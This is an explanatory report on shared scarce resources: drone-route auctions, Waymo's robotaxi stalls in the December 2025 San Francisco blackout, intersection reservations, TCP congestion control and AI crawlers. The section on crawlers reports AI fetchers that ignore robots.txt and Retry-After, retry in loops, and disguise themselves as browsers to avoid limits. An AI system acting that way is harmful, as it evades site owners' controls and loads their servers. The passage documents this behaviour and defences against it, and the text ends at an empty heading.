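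In the model, a drone waits at a private spot until it can start, and vanishes when it reaches its destination. Prioritized planning therefore always finds a route, as it does on a well-formed warehouse floor. These assumptions also allow tests with 3,000 drones on a map with 819 free squares. Real delivery drones, however, hover while they lower a parcel, fly home, and may queue for a landing pad. If drones in the model stayed in the way, Friedrich and colleagues could still guarantee a plan by leaving some on the ground, but the mechanisms would handle fewer drones.

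In this model, everyone also reports at the same time and the planner plans once, whereas real orders arrive all day. A provider could collect requests for a minute and hold an auction for each batch, but each batch would take the earlier ones' routes as fixed, so filing early would again be an advantage. The clinic's request at 11:55 would reach a corridor that the restaurant chain had bought at nine. Reopening old sales would help the clinic but make every reservation uncertain. Separate auctions for each stretch of a route, taken together, also fail to make honest bidding the best strategy. Friedrich and colleagues point out that, for an earlier design of this kind, honesty had been shown to be the best strategy only for bidders who look no further than their next move.

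VCG measures urgency by what an operator is willing to pay, which partly reflects how much money it has. A public clinic with a small budget may offer 2 to avoid a delay that endangers a patient, while a restaurant chain offers 5 to keep a meal hot. Under VCG, the meal would go first. Regulators could reserve the top priority for medical flights, or use credits instead of money, as Kim and colleagues propose for landing times.

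VCG payments also fail when bidders cooperate. Suppose A's path crosses those of B and C, which do not interfere with each other. Waiting costs A 5, and B and C 2 each. If all are honest, A goes first and pays 4. If B alone claims a cost of 10, it and C go first, but B pays 3 to save 2. If B and C both claim 10, they go first and save 4 in total, while A bears a cost of 5. Neither B nor C pays anything, because the other's claim alone would be enough to make A wait.

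B and C can do this without a secret agreement if they belong to the same company. Friedrich and colleagues treat each drone as a separate operator, but around Dallas two companies fly all the deliveries in the shared areas. The planner could treat a whole fleet as one bidder when it computes VCG payments and charge the company for the delay its fleet causes everyone else, which would prevent this trick. But the planner would have to know which drones share an owner, and companies could still make deals with each other.

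A VCG auction would also need one body to see every report, choose the plan and collect the money. The providers under F3548-21 have no such body, only a directory and a duty to exchange plans. Under the proposed American rule, an operator could be its own provider, and would then be bidding in an auction that it helped to run.

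## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Driverless taxis settle most questions of right of way themselves as they come up, but refer some doubtful ones to remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco raised such doubts for hundreds of cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, on the same evening. The remote staff could not answer fast enough, and cars stopped in traffic lanes and junctions.

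### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

A fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to AP's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark on major roads, police directed traffic by hand, and the city advised residents to stay at home. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) gave this timeline:

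- **Noon.** Some traffic lights were already dark. Waymo's cars crossed these junctions without notable problems.
- **About 3 p.m.** Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power.
- **About 5 p.m.** The cars' requests for confirmation from remote staff rose far above the usual number. Replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions.
- **About 5:55 p.m.** Waymo suspended its service and began parking cars or calling them back to the depot.
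- **The next day.** Waymo resumed service, except in areas that still had no power.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, or about two per car. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and crews had to collect the rest. Some later accounts misreported the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, although only 829 cars had been in the area.

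The count is a poor measure of how much Waymo's cars slowed the city. It includes cars held up by ordinary traffic jams, and it treats a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one. San Francisco's county transportation authority, the SFCTA, reports that Waymo later declined to tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

According to the SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

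### A check meant for rare doubts

Waymo's remote staff advise the cars but do not drive them. When a car is unsure, it asks for help, a staff member suggests the safest action, and the car normally follows the suggestion. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a specialist team in the United States can move a stopped car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 people were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars. This works as long as few cars need help at the same time.

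Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they normally do this without help. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but sometimes a car first asked for confirmation and waited for a person to reply. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo introduced this check as a precaution when its service was young, and it had worked in smaller outages.

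The check relied on cars needing help independently of one another. On a normal day, one car's trouble with a fallen branch makes it no more likely that another car will need help. In a blackout, every car in the area has the same reason to request help, so a larger fleet sends more requests at once.

A simple queue model illustrates what happens next, using hypothetical numbers rather than Waymo's. If 20 staff handle requests from the city and each request takes two minutes, they can answer ten a minute.

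| Requests per minute | Cars waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for a new request | Cars waiting after an hour | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | almost none | almost none | almost none | almost none |
| 9 | about 5 | half a minute | about 5 | half a minute |
| 12 | 60 | 6 minutes | 120 | 12 minutes |
| 15 | 150 | 15 minutes | 300 | 30 minutes |
| 20 | 300 | 30 minutes | 600 | 60 minutes |

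At up to nine requests a minute, the staff keep pace except during short random bunches. At 12 a minute, the queue grows by two cars a minute, and the wait keeps growing until the overload ends. The first few minutes do not look alarming, because a queue of ten cars means a wait of only one minute.

A real fleet would not follow the last rows exactly, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Suppose 400 cars are out and each needs a confirmation after every 20 minutes of driving. They send 20 requests a minute at first, but the rate falls as cars stop. The queue stops growing when 200 cars are still driving and sending ten requests a minute, as many as the staff can answer. The other 200 are stopped, each for 20 minutes at a time, and obstruct everyone else.

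Doubling the staff to 40 would barely match the original demand. If each of the 400 cars sent only one request an hour, there would be fewer than seven requests a minute, and the original 20 people could answer them almost at once.

Poor phone reception may have worsened the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that outside experts suspected a loss of mobile service. Two days after the blackout, a Waymo spokesperson said the outage's effect on local connectivity had delayed some confirmations, according to LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*. A bad connection makes each request take longer, so staff can handle fewer of them. If requests took three minutes instead of two, the 20 staff in the example could answer fewer than seven a minute. In its January filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests.

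### Cars that blocked other cars

A resident told AP that he saw five Waymos crowding the junction outside his flat. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He points out that staff might have to free the cars in a certain order, or several at once, to clear such a jam. That is hard if the company's system treats each car as independent.

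Suppose car 1 has stopped in the exit from a junction, and car 2 is behind it in the middle. If staff answer car 2's request first, they spend two minutes on a car that still cannot move. By the time car 1 has gone, pedestrians and other traffic have moved, so someone may have to look at car 2 again. If the cars are deadlocked, someone has to move one of them aside. Smith speculated that poor sorting and queuing of requests had made the delays longer than a staff shortage alone would have.

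The order also matters to people outside the cars. A car in front of a fire engine is more urgent than one in an empty side street, but its request may look the same. Waymo had to learn about the fire engine by telephone, and that line was overloaded too. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for emergency services, and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. This resembled the priority inversion on Mars Pathfinder, where urgent work waited behind routine work.

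### Koopman's reading and Waymo's changes

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told AP that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the trouble started. By Waymo's timeline, that would have been around 5 p.m., nearly an hour before it did. In the example with 15 requests a minute, 55 minutes of delay adds 275 cars to the queue. An earlier suspension would not have ended the requests immediately, since cars with passengers would still have had to cross dark junctions to finish their trips.

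Waymo called the blackout a novel challenge and said its cars had recognised dark signals correctly in the vast majority of cases. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, told Axios that the problem should have been obvious, since "California loses power all the time."

The two accounts describe the same queue and differ mainly on whether the company should have foreseen it. Waymo's remedies support Koopman's account. One is an internal alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which suggests that nobody was watching that number closely in December. Waymo can also now mark a region as blacked out. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes a Waymo manager as saying that cars in such a region no longer need to send requests about dark lights. The company also told the city that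 it had trained its hotline staff further, improved its ability to add staff in a major incident, and introduced a way to sort problems by urgency.

Dropping the check prevents most of the overload, which would be expensive to do by hiring more staff. It also means that staff no longer review a car's decision when streets are least predictable. One passenger quoted by Transport Topics (2025) thought his car had stopped because so many people were crossing on foot without signals. The safety benefit of the check depends on how often staff told a car not to go.

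### Hearings and new rules

At a California Public Utilities Commission conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo claimed that the number of stops was confidential, but it published the number three weeks later. At a city hearing on 2 March, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo apologised for the communication failures but would not say how many staff it had added for surges. Fire and emergency officials wanted the city's "avoid the area" notices to feed directly into Waymo's software, but the company's representative could not commit to that. The SFCTA is using a federal grant to work out emergency procedures with neighbouring Contra Costa County, and supervisors asked Waymo to take part.

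The state has more power over robotaxis than the city does. Its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules on 28 April, and the parts on emergencies took effect on 1 July. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Local officials can send an electronic order that closes an emergency zone to driverless cars. A fleet must leave such a zone within two minutes (CCJ, *California sets rules for driverless trucking*). Police can issue notices for traffic violations, and the company has 72 hours to respond (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

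The 30-second rule deals with the 53-minute hold, and the zones give emergency crews a form of priority that does not depend on a telephone queue. Neither ensures that a car can move, and one that is waiting for advice or stuck behind another car may be unable to leave within the two minutes the order allows.

Senator Edward Markey investigated remote assistance at seven companies, found that only Waymo used overseas staff, and asked the federal road safety agency to look into the practice, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Markey's office (2026) said he would propose standards for the staff's location and qualifications and for connection delay. Waymo told the city that the location of its staff had made no difference in December. If the cars stalled because remote staff answered too few of their requests, limits on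 location and delay would not have prevented the stalls.

### Other fleets and other causes in 2026

The largest known stall since then was in Wuhan, China, where at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road on the evening of 31 March 2026. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that police blamed a "system failure". One passenger was stuck for nearly two hours on a ring road with lorries passing on both sides. His calls from the car's screen cut off automatically, as City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports. Nobody was hurt. *China's Autonomous Driving Permit Suspension* (Miller, 2026), an article for investors, attributes the stall to a failed cloud system and says that China stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars on 29 April. If the cloud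 system was the cause, the Wuhan cars depended on one computer system, much as the San Francisco cars depended on one group of people.

San Francisco had two more stalls that year. On 4 July, three days after the new state rules took effect, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display near the Golden Gate Bridge. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some ran out of charge and blocked the road. The stalled cars added to the existing congestion, since a car that runs out of charge in a queue needs a tow truck, which has to get through the same traffic. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service again on 18 November after several cars stopped at flooded streets and caused jams.

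The November stall involved far fewer cars than the blackout, but both later incidents had causes that the blackout update does not cover. The update gives the fleet information about dark traffic lights, but a storm or a crowd can also make many cars uncertain at once.

### Reserving a path through a junction

Robotaxis at a dark junction have no quick way to agree on who goes first. Nearly two decades earlier, Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, proposed giving driverless cars one. A computer at each junction, the intersection manager, takes reservations for space and time:

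1. An approaching car sends the manager its expected arrival time and speed, the way it wants to turn, and its size and acceleration.
2. The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path, with a safety margin, to see which tiles the car would occupy at each moment.
3. If another car has already reserved any of those tiles for the same moment, the manager tries again with a different speed profile. If that fails too, it rejects the request.
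4. Otherwise it reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation that specifies how the car must accelerate.
5. A rejected car slows down and asks again after a delay of up to half a second. No car may enter without a reservation.

A car gets all the tiles it needs or none, as in the solution to the dining philosophers problem where a philosopher must pick up both forks at once. Each reservation covers a tile only for the fraction of a second in which the car is on it, so little space is wasted and cars from different directions can cross within moments of each other.

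The first version of the system still jammed because it did not let cars accelerate inside the junction. A car that had slowed down while waiting crossed slowly, occupied its tiles for longer and made the next car slow down more. When the junction had only one tile and traffic was heavy, traffic eventually stopped. Dresner and Stone also found that cars at the back of a lane could reserve tiles that the front car needed, but not use them because the front car was in the way. The manager now rejects requests from cars that seem to be farther back than one it has just turned down.

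In simulations of a junction with one lane in each direction and about one car arriving per second, traffic lights with cycles of 10, 30 and 50 seconds were all over capacity. A reservation system with four tiles added less than a tenth of a second to the average journey. At a junction with three lanes in each direction, where cars could turn, the average delay with reservations never rose above about 0.35 seconds.

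These results assume that every car is driverless and obeys the manager. They compare the system with lights on fixed cycles, which are easier to beat than lights that respond to traffic. All the tests were at a single junction, so they do not show what happens when the street beyond it is full.

### Human drivers, ambulances and power cuts

Human drivers cannot send reservation requests, so Dresner and Stone kept the traffic lights for them. The manager treats every lane with a green light as if a human driver could be anywhere in it, and driverless cars may cross on red if they have reserved free tiles. When half the cars had human drivers, the average delay fell only a little. When 5 per cent did, giving a green light to one lane at a time cut the average delay sharply, but human drivers in light traffic waited longer than at an ordinary light. Only about 1,000 of the cars in San Francisco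 are Waymos, so a reservation system there would offer little benefit for now.

Emergency vehicles are easier to accommodate. When one approaches, the manager gives reservations only to cars in the emergency vehicle's lane, so the cars ahead of it clear the junction. This resembles priority inheritance, because the cars in front of an ambulance receive its priority. Emergency vehicles had shorter delays than other cars, and the difference grew with traffic. The system would need a secret key or something similar to stop ordinary cars from posing as ambulances.

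Other researchers have replaced first come, first served with payment. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) describes an auction by Matteo Vasirani and Sascha Ossowski that lets drivers in a hurry bid for reservations. A bidder behind a car whose driver is in no hurry still has to wait, so the price would have to cover every car ahead in the lane.

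A lost message can only delay a car, because a car that receives no confirmation stays out of the junction. But in any of these versions, if the manager loses power, all the cars stop at the line, as many Waymos did in December. The junction would need a backup battery, or the cars would need a rule for crossing without the manager, such as the four-way stop. In *Replacing the Stop Sign*, VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone (2008) proposed a system with no manager, mainly because equipping every junction would cost too much. Such a system could keep working in a blackout as long as the cars could communicate directly.

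Cars also need to be told when something has gone wrong. Dresner and Stone simulated a crash in a junction with six lanes in each direction, where a software manager grants cars reservations to cross and the cars rely on it, ignoring apparent near misses. On average, 91 cars crashed within a minute if the manager did nothing, about three if it stopped granting reservations, and fewer than two if it also warned every car by radio.

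A reservation system would have solved only part of San Francisco's problem. It could have determined which of two Waymos should go first without using any staff time, but it could not have predicted whether a pedestrian was about to step off the kerb or whether a human driver would wait their turn.

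## Internet traffic, from the 1986 collapse to AI crawlers

Each computer on the internet decides for itself how fast to send data, with no equivalent of an intersection manager. The routers between computers forward what they can and discard the rest. This works because most senders follow a protocol that makes them slow down when data goes missing, a rule engineers added after the network collapsed in 1986. Crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, often have no similar rule for slowing down when they overload a website, and AI companies now run many of them.

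### The collapse of October 1986

Computers split the data they send into packets. The receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive, and if no acknowledgment comes back in time, the sender resends the packet. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson and Karels, 1988) reports that in October 1986 the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. At that speed a 512-byte packet takes more than a minute and a half to send.

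Nagle (1984), in *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks*, had described the mechanism almost three years earlier, after provoking it on a private network at Ford Aerospace. When a queue builds up at a router, acknowledgements take longer. If a sender's timer runs out while its packet is still in the queue, the sender adds a second copy. Suppose a link carries ten packets a second and 400 are waiting, so a new packet takes 40 seconds to get through. If each sender resends every ten seconds, it adds three copies before the original arrives, and three quarters of the link's traffic is then useless. The copies lengthen the queue, which makes more timers run out.

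Nagle found that congestion collapse is stable, so a network can stay jammed after the burst of traffic that started it has passed. Adding memory to routers makes the collapse worse, because longer queues hold more retransmitted copies of packets before the routers discard any.

Senders' retransmission timers contributed to the 1986 collapse. The TCP standard suggested resending a packet if no acknowledgement arrived within twice the average round-trip time, which is the time from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement. Jacobson and Karels calculated that this works only when the network is at most 30 per cent full. At 75 per cent, round-trip times can vary by a factor of sixteen, so senders resend packets that are merely late.

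### Slow start, additive increase and multiplicative decrease

Jacobson's remedy rests on one principle: a connection that is running steadily should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left. Acknowledgements show when that happens, and they come back no faster than the slowest link on the path can carry the packets. The sender also keeps a window, a limit on how many unacknowledged packets it may have under way. It then works as follows:

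1. **A patient timer.** The sender tracks how much round trips vary as well as their average. It waits for the average plus four times the variation before it repeats a packet.
2. **Slow start.** The window begins at one packet and grows by one for each acknowledgement, so it doubles every round trip. Without this step, a computer on a fast local network could send a burst at 200 times the speed of the long-distance link behind it.
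3. **Additive increase.** Once the window nears the size that last caused trouble, it grows by only one packet per round trip.
4. **Multiplicative decrease.** Damage in transit rarely destroys packets, so the sender treats a missing one as a sign of congestion and halves its target. It restarts from one packet, uses slow start to reach the target, and then returns to additive increase.

For example, if a packet is lost when the window is 32, the target becomes 16. Slow start reaches 16 in four round trips, and additive increase takes another 16 round trips to return to 32. The sender cuts its window sharply and increases it gradually because a network fills up much faster than it recovers. A queue at a full link shrinks only while senders transmit less than the link can carry.

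Jacobson and Karels tested this with four transfers that started three seconds apart and shared one link. Under the old rules, 4,000 of 11,000 packets were repeats, the transfers wasted about a quarter of the link's capacity, and one transfer got a twelfth of its fair share. Under the new rules, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats and the transfers used the whole link. Two transfers still ran at 8 kilobytes per second and the other two at 4.5, because two of the receiving computers ran older software that acknowledged packets in batches.

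### How two unequal senders reach equal shares

Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, explained why this combination also tends to divide a link evenly. Suppose a link can carry 100 packets per round trip, and sender A has 80 of them and sender B has 20. Each sender adds one packet to its window every round trip, unless the link is full, in which case it halves its window.

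| Moment | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link full | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Both halve | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Link full, 25 round trips later | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Both halve | 32.5 | 17.5 | 15 |
| Link full, 25 round trips later | 57.5 | 42.5 | 15 |
| Both halve | 28.75 | 21.25 | 7.5 |
| Link full, 25 round trips later | 53.75 | 46.25 | 7.5 |

Adding the same amount to both senders' rates leaves the gap between them unchanged, and halving both rates halves it. Neither sender needs information about the link's capacity or the other sender. Chiu and Jain measure fairness as the square of the sum of the shares, divided by the number of senders times the sum of the squared shares, which equals 1 when the shares are equal. In the example, fairness rises from 0.74 to 0.99 in 75 round trips, or 7.5 seconds if each takes a tenth of a second.

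Other rules would not even out the same 80 and 20 packets. If both senders subtracted ten packets instead of halving, they would alternate between 80 and 20 and 70 and 10. If they grew and shrank by percentages, A would always have four times as much as B. If they grew by percentages and shrank by subtraction, the gap would widen, with A going from 80 to 70 to 87.5 while B went from 20 to 10 to 12.5. Chiu and Jain proved that when senders know only whether the link is overloaded, a simple linear rule must cut by a percentage and include a fixed amount in each increase.

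The proof assumes that all senders get the same signal at the same moment, which Gorinsky and Vin (2002), in *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms*, call a well-known unrealistic assumption. On a real link, a router may discard one of A's packets and none of B's. Floyd and Fall (1998), in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, note that a connection's speed is inversely proportional to its round-trip time, since a distant sender adds its one packet less often. The equal shares also go to connections, not people, so a program that opens nine connections against a neighbour's one gets about 90 per cent of the link.

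### Back-off and jitter

A sender whose packets keep failing also has to decide how long to wait between attempts. Under exponential back-off, it doubles the wait each time. Jacobson and Karels argued that no rule that increases the wait more slowly can work in general when a sender doesn't know how many others are competing, though such rules are enough when the number is known and limited.

Doubling the wait after each failure doesn't stop programs that start together from retrying together. Suppose 1,000 programs lose contact with a server at the same moment. The server can answer 100 requests a second and rejects the rest. The programs all wait one second, then two, then four, so they return together after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds, and so on. Each wave gets 100 of them through, and the tenth and last wave arrives after 1,023 seconds. The server takes 17 minutes to do ten seconds' work and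 is idle for nearly all of that time. Retrying every second would be quicker if rejections used no capacity, but they do, and enough of them leave none for answers.

The usual fix is jitter, which means each program waits a random time between zero and its current limit. By the time the limit reaches 16 seconds, even if all 1,000 programs were still retrying, they would average only 63 requests a second, so nearly all of them succeed within about half a minute. Random waits could also free Dijkstra's philosophers from their livelock.

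### Senders that do not slow down

Nothing in the network forces a sender to follow any of these rules. Floyd (2000), in *Congestion Control Principles*, warned of an arms race in which vendors compete to sell a "faster TCP" (TCP is the protocol that contains Jacobson's rules) until the internet is permanently congested. Web browsers were already taking a larger share of bandwidth without changing TCP, by opening several connections at once.

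In Floyd's simulation, three TCP connections share a link with one sender that never slows down. That sender's packets must later cross a second link with only 9 per cent of the first one's capacity. When it sends at 0.7 per cent of the shared link's capacity, the TCP connections together deliver data at 98.5 per cent of that capacity. When it sends at 131.5 per cent, they deliver 2.4 per cent. The sender itself never gets more than 8.4 per cent through. Its other packets crowd out TCP traffic on the shared link before a router discards them further along.

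Connections can also share bandwidth unfairly without deliberate aggression. Google's BBR estimates a link's speed and delay instead of waiting for packet loss. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness of Congestion-Based Congestion Control*, found that BBR connections with long round trips take bandwidth from those with short ones, the reverse of the bias in older protocols. In simulations, *BBR Fairness Evaluation Using NS-3* (2024) found unfair sharing both among BBR connections and between BBR and Cubic, a common protocol that responds to packet loss. BBR responds to congestion, but by a different rule from the connections around it, and Google could introduce it without anyone's permission.

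Jacobson and Karels had already conceded that senders' own rules could prevent overload but could not guarantee fair shares, because only routers see enough traffic to enforce fairness. The debate of the 1990s was about how routers should enforce it.

Fair queueing gives each connection its own queue and serves the queues in turn, so a connection that sends too much mainly lengthens its own queue. Nagle proposed it in *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage* (1985), which treated congestion as a question of which packet to send next instead of how many to store. In Floyd and Fall's simulations, equal turns held one unresponsive sender to about 25 per cent of a link that it shared with three TCP connections, and almost all of the link's capacity still carried useful traffic. With three unresponsive senders and one TCP connection, useful traffic fell to 35 per cent of normal, compared with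 10 per cent without equal turns, because the router was still giving turns to packets that another router would drop.

Floyd and Fall preferred **penalties**. Routers would identify heavy connections that do not slow down when they lose packets, and restrict only those. This takes less record-keeping than a separate queue for every connection, and it gives programmers a reason to write software that slows down.

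**Congestion pricing** would charge senders for the delay they impose on others, like the toll on Pigou's narrow road. The economists Jeffrey MacKie-Mason and Hal Varian proposed that each packet carry a bid. A busy router would admit the packets with the highest bids and charge each of them the highest rejected bid, so a packet on an idle link would travel free. Floyd and Fall thought relying on prices alone would be a "risky gamble", because providers would have to add capacity and introduce workable charges faster than unresponsive traffic grew. Most households still pay a flat fee, while forms of fair queueing are now common in Linux systems and home routers.

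### What AI crawlers do to websites

Crawlers mostly use TCP or protocols with similar rules, so they slow down when a link is full. But they usually exhaust a resource other than bandwidth. A request of a few hundred bytes can make a server assemble a page from its database, and a thousand such requests can occupy all its processors while the link is nearly empty. No packets are lost, so the crawler gets no signal to slow down.

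Staff at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, that bandwidth for images and video had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, largely because programs were collecting images for AI models. Bots accounted for about 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of the most resource-intensive traffic, so per page viewed, a bot caused about three and a half times as much of this traffic as a person.

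The difference comes from caching. According to Wikimedia slides from July 2025, the foundation keeps copies of popular pages in five caching centres. People mostly want the same few pages, which those centres can supply. Crawlers visit everything, including pages nobody has opened for months, and those requests go through to one of two main data centres. The system can absorb millions of people looking up a new pope, but it copes much less well with the same number of requests for different pages. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which the share of requests a cache could not answer doubled when AI traffic made up a quarter of the total, and tripled when it made up all of it.

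Smaller operators have less capacity to absorb crawler traffic. Many open-source projects were struggling with aggressive AI crawlers by spring 2025, according to Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025). Drew DeVault, who founded the code-hosting site SourceHut, wrote that March that fending them off had taken between 20 and 100 per cent of his working time each week for months. He accused the companies of externalising their costs, as economists say drivers do on the narrow road. Weinberg (2025), in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, found disruption at many online museum and library collections, though not all, and reported that bots tend to arrive in bursts. Most collections noticed the bots only once their sites were suffering.

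Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, found that page fetches triggered by people's questions to AI assistants grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, according to Chen and colleagues. In November 2026, the consultant Doug Dawson wrote in CircleID's *Beware the Bots* that bot traffic had overtaken human traffic by May and had since reached nearly two thirds of the total. That figure includes many bots that have nothing to do with AI.

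Bots are also getting harder to count. Wikimedia recorded unusually high readership in May and June 2025, much of it apparently from Brazil. After improving its detection software, it attributed much of the increase to bots built to pass as people, according to heise online's article *Wikipedia*.

### Requests to stay away or slow down

Websites have two standard ways to ask crawlers for restraint. The older one, robots.txt, dates from 1994 and lists which pages crawlers may fetch. *terms.txt* (2026) points out that the server does nothing to enforce it. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) reviews research that found compliance varies by type of bot. One study that Chen and colleagues cite found that scrapers comply less as the rules get stricter. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites work that found moderate compliance among AI bots and attributed some violations to impostors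 using a known crawler's name.

The other is Retry-After, a line in an error message that states how long to wait before trying again. It is the nearest thing a website has to a lost packet. Between September and November 2026 Chen and colleagues put test pages on two servers of their own, asked AI search services about them, and logged the requests that followed. When a server was overloaded and asked for a ten-second pause, no service waited and then tried again:

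| Service | Requests robots.txt | Usual requests per question | After an error with a ten-second Retry-After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | 1 | Retried too early in one test, gave up in the other |
| Anthropic | Yes | 1 | Gave up |
| xAI | No | 6, sent in parallel | Sent its usual overlapping requests |

Giving up puts the least load on a struggling server, although the user gets no answer from that page. xAI's fetcher sent 4 to 14 requests for missing or forbidden pages, and 57 to 77 when a server redirected it in an endless loop. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply because a person's question starts each fetch. The test servers were new and tiny, so the tests measured how the fetchers behave but not how much load they put on established sites.

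All three services do reduce load in another way, by reusing stored copies of pages to answer other customers. OpenAI's copies last about half an hour, and those of Anthropic and xAI can last a day or more. Answers may be out of date, because the services largely ignore websites' instructions about how long a copy stays valid.

Chen and colleagues suggest that fetchers could label each request as essential or exploratory, so that an overloaded server could answer the essential ones first. If nobody checked the labels or charged for essential requests, fetchers would soon label every request essential, like the rival firms that call their parcels urgent at the warehouse crossing.

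### Rate limits and the problem of identity

A website can also enforce a limit itself, for example by accepting only ten requests a minute from any one internet address. This resembles fair queueing and has the same weakness, because a crawler with 5,000 addresses can still send 50,000 requests a minute. xAI's requests in the 2026 tests came from more than a thousand networks and carried the names of ordinary browsers, so a server could not have singled them out by address or by name.

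Bots that identify themselves risk being blocked, but Wikimedia's latest rules try to encourage operators to identify their bots by offering higher request limits. According to a March 2026 notice copied in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026), about 33 per cent of requests to Wikimedia's programming interfaces came from unidentified sources. The foundation planned to introduce low limits for anonymous requests in March and higher ones for identified users in April. Trusted community bots are exempt, and companies that need large volumes can use a separate service, Wikimedia Enterprise. The limits still depend on telling anonymous visitors apart, so a crawler that imitates thousands of separate readers can stay below them.

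Cryptographic signatures would make a crawler's identity harder to fake. Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth lets a crawler sign its requests, so a website can set a single limit for the company that runs it, however many addresses the company uses. The signatures do not reveal who sent unsigned requests.

### Proof-of-work checks and payment

Some sites make every visitor's browser do a computation before granting access. Anubis, a free program that the developer Xe Iaso released in January 2025, requires each new browser to find a number that, when combined with a given text and scrambled by a standard formula, produces a result starting with a set number of zeros. If the result is in base 16 and must start with four zeros, the browser needs 16 × 16 × 16 × 16 = 65,536 attempts on average, while the server can check the answer with one.

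The software project GNOME reported in 2025 that only 3 per cent of 81,000 requests received in about two and a half hours passed the check. Some of the other 97 per cent may have come from people who closed the page, but that share is too large for them to account for much of it.

The check probably succeeds more because many crawlers never attempt the puzzle than because solving it takes much computation. A modern processor makes 65,536 attempts in a fraction of a second, and one solution can admit a visitor for days. The puzzle runs as a script in the page, and Chen and colleagues saw no sign that any of the three AI services runs such scripts. A crawler that does run them gets through with little computation, and in August 2025 the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that some had learned to. Harder puzzles would require more computation from crawlers, but they would also slow down people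 with old phones. The check also turns away fetchers that look up one page for one person.

In July 2025, Cloudflare introduced pay per crawl, which lets sites charge crawlers for access. A participating site responds to a crawler with the "payment required" error code and a price. The crawler can repeat the request with an agreement to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money. There is little public evidence so far on how many crawlers pay or whether traffic has fallen.

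A price per fetch works better as a congestion charge than as payment for content. Suppose a page costs one cent to fetch and 1,000 people ask an AI service about it in a day. A service that keeps its copy all day pays one cent, and one that renews it every half hour pays at most 48 cents. Both payments track the load on the server, since answering from a stored copy adds none. But the publisher earns almost nothing from the 1,000 readers, and Chen and colleagues note that it cannot find out how many readers there were.

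The charge also falls only on crawlers that identify themselves. One that passes as a human reader pays nothing, so charging works only if the site can detect crawlers well. Network companies have the same difficulty. Dawson reports that Lumen, an American network operator, has begun billing bot networks for the traffic they send instead of the capacity they reserve, but he expects that most internet providers will not know where their bot traffic comes from.

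## Experiments in which language-model agents compete for a limited resource

An agent built on a language model chooses each action by reading a description of its situation, so researchers can't tell from its code how a group of them will share a resource and have to run the group to find out. Most experiments have used small games with known solutions, such as the dining philosophers, a bar that is worth visiting only when it isn't full, and an auction for shares of one resource. The agents did badly in many of these tests, though some of the comparisons make them look worse than they were.

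### Models as dining philosophers

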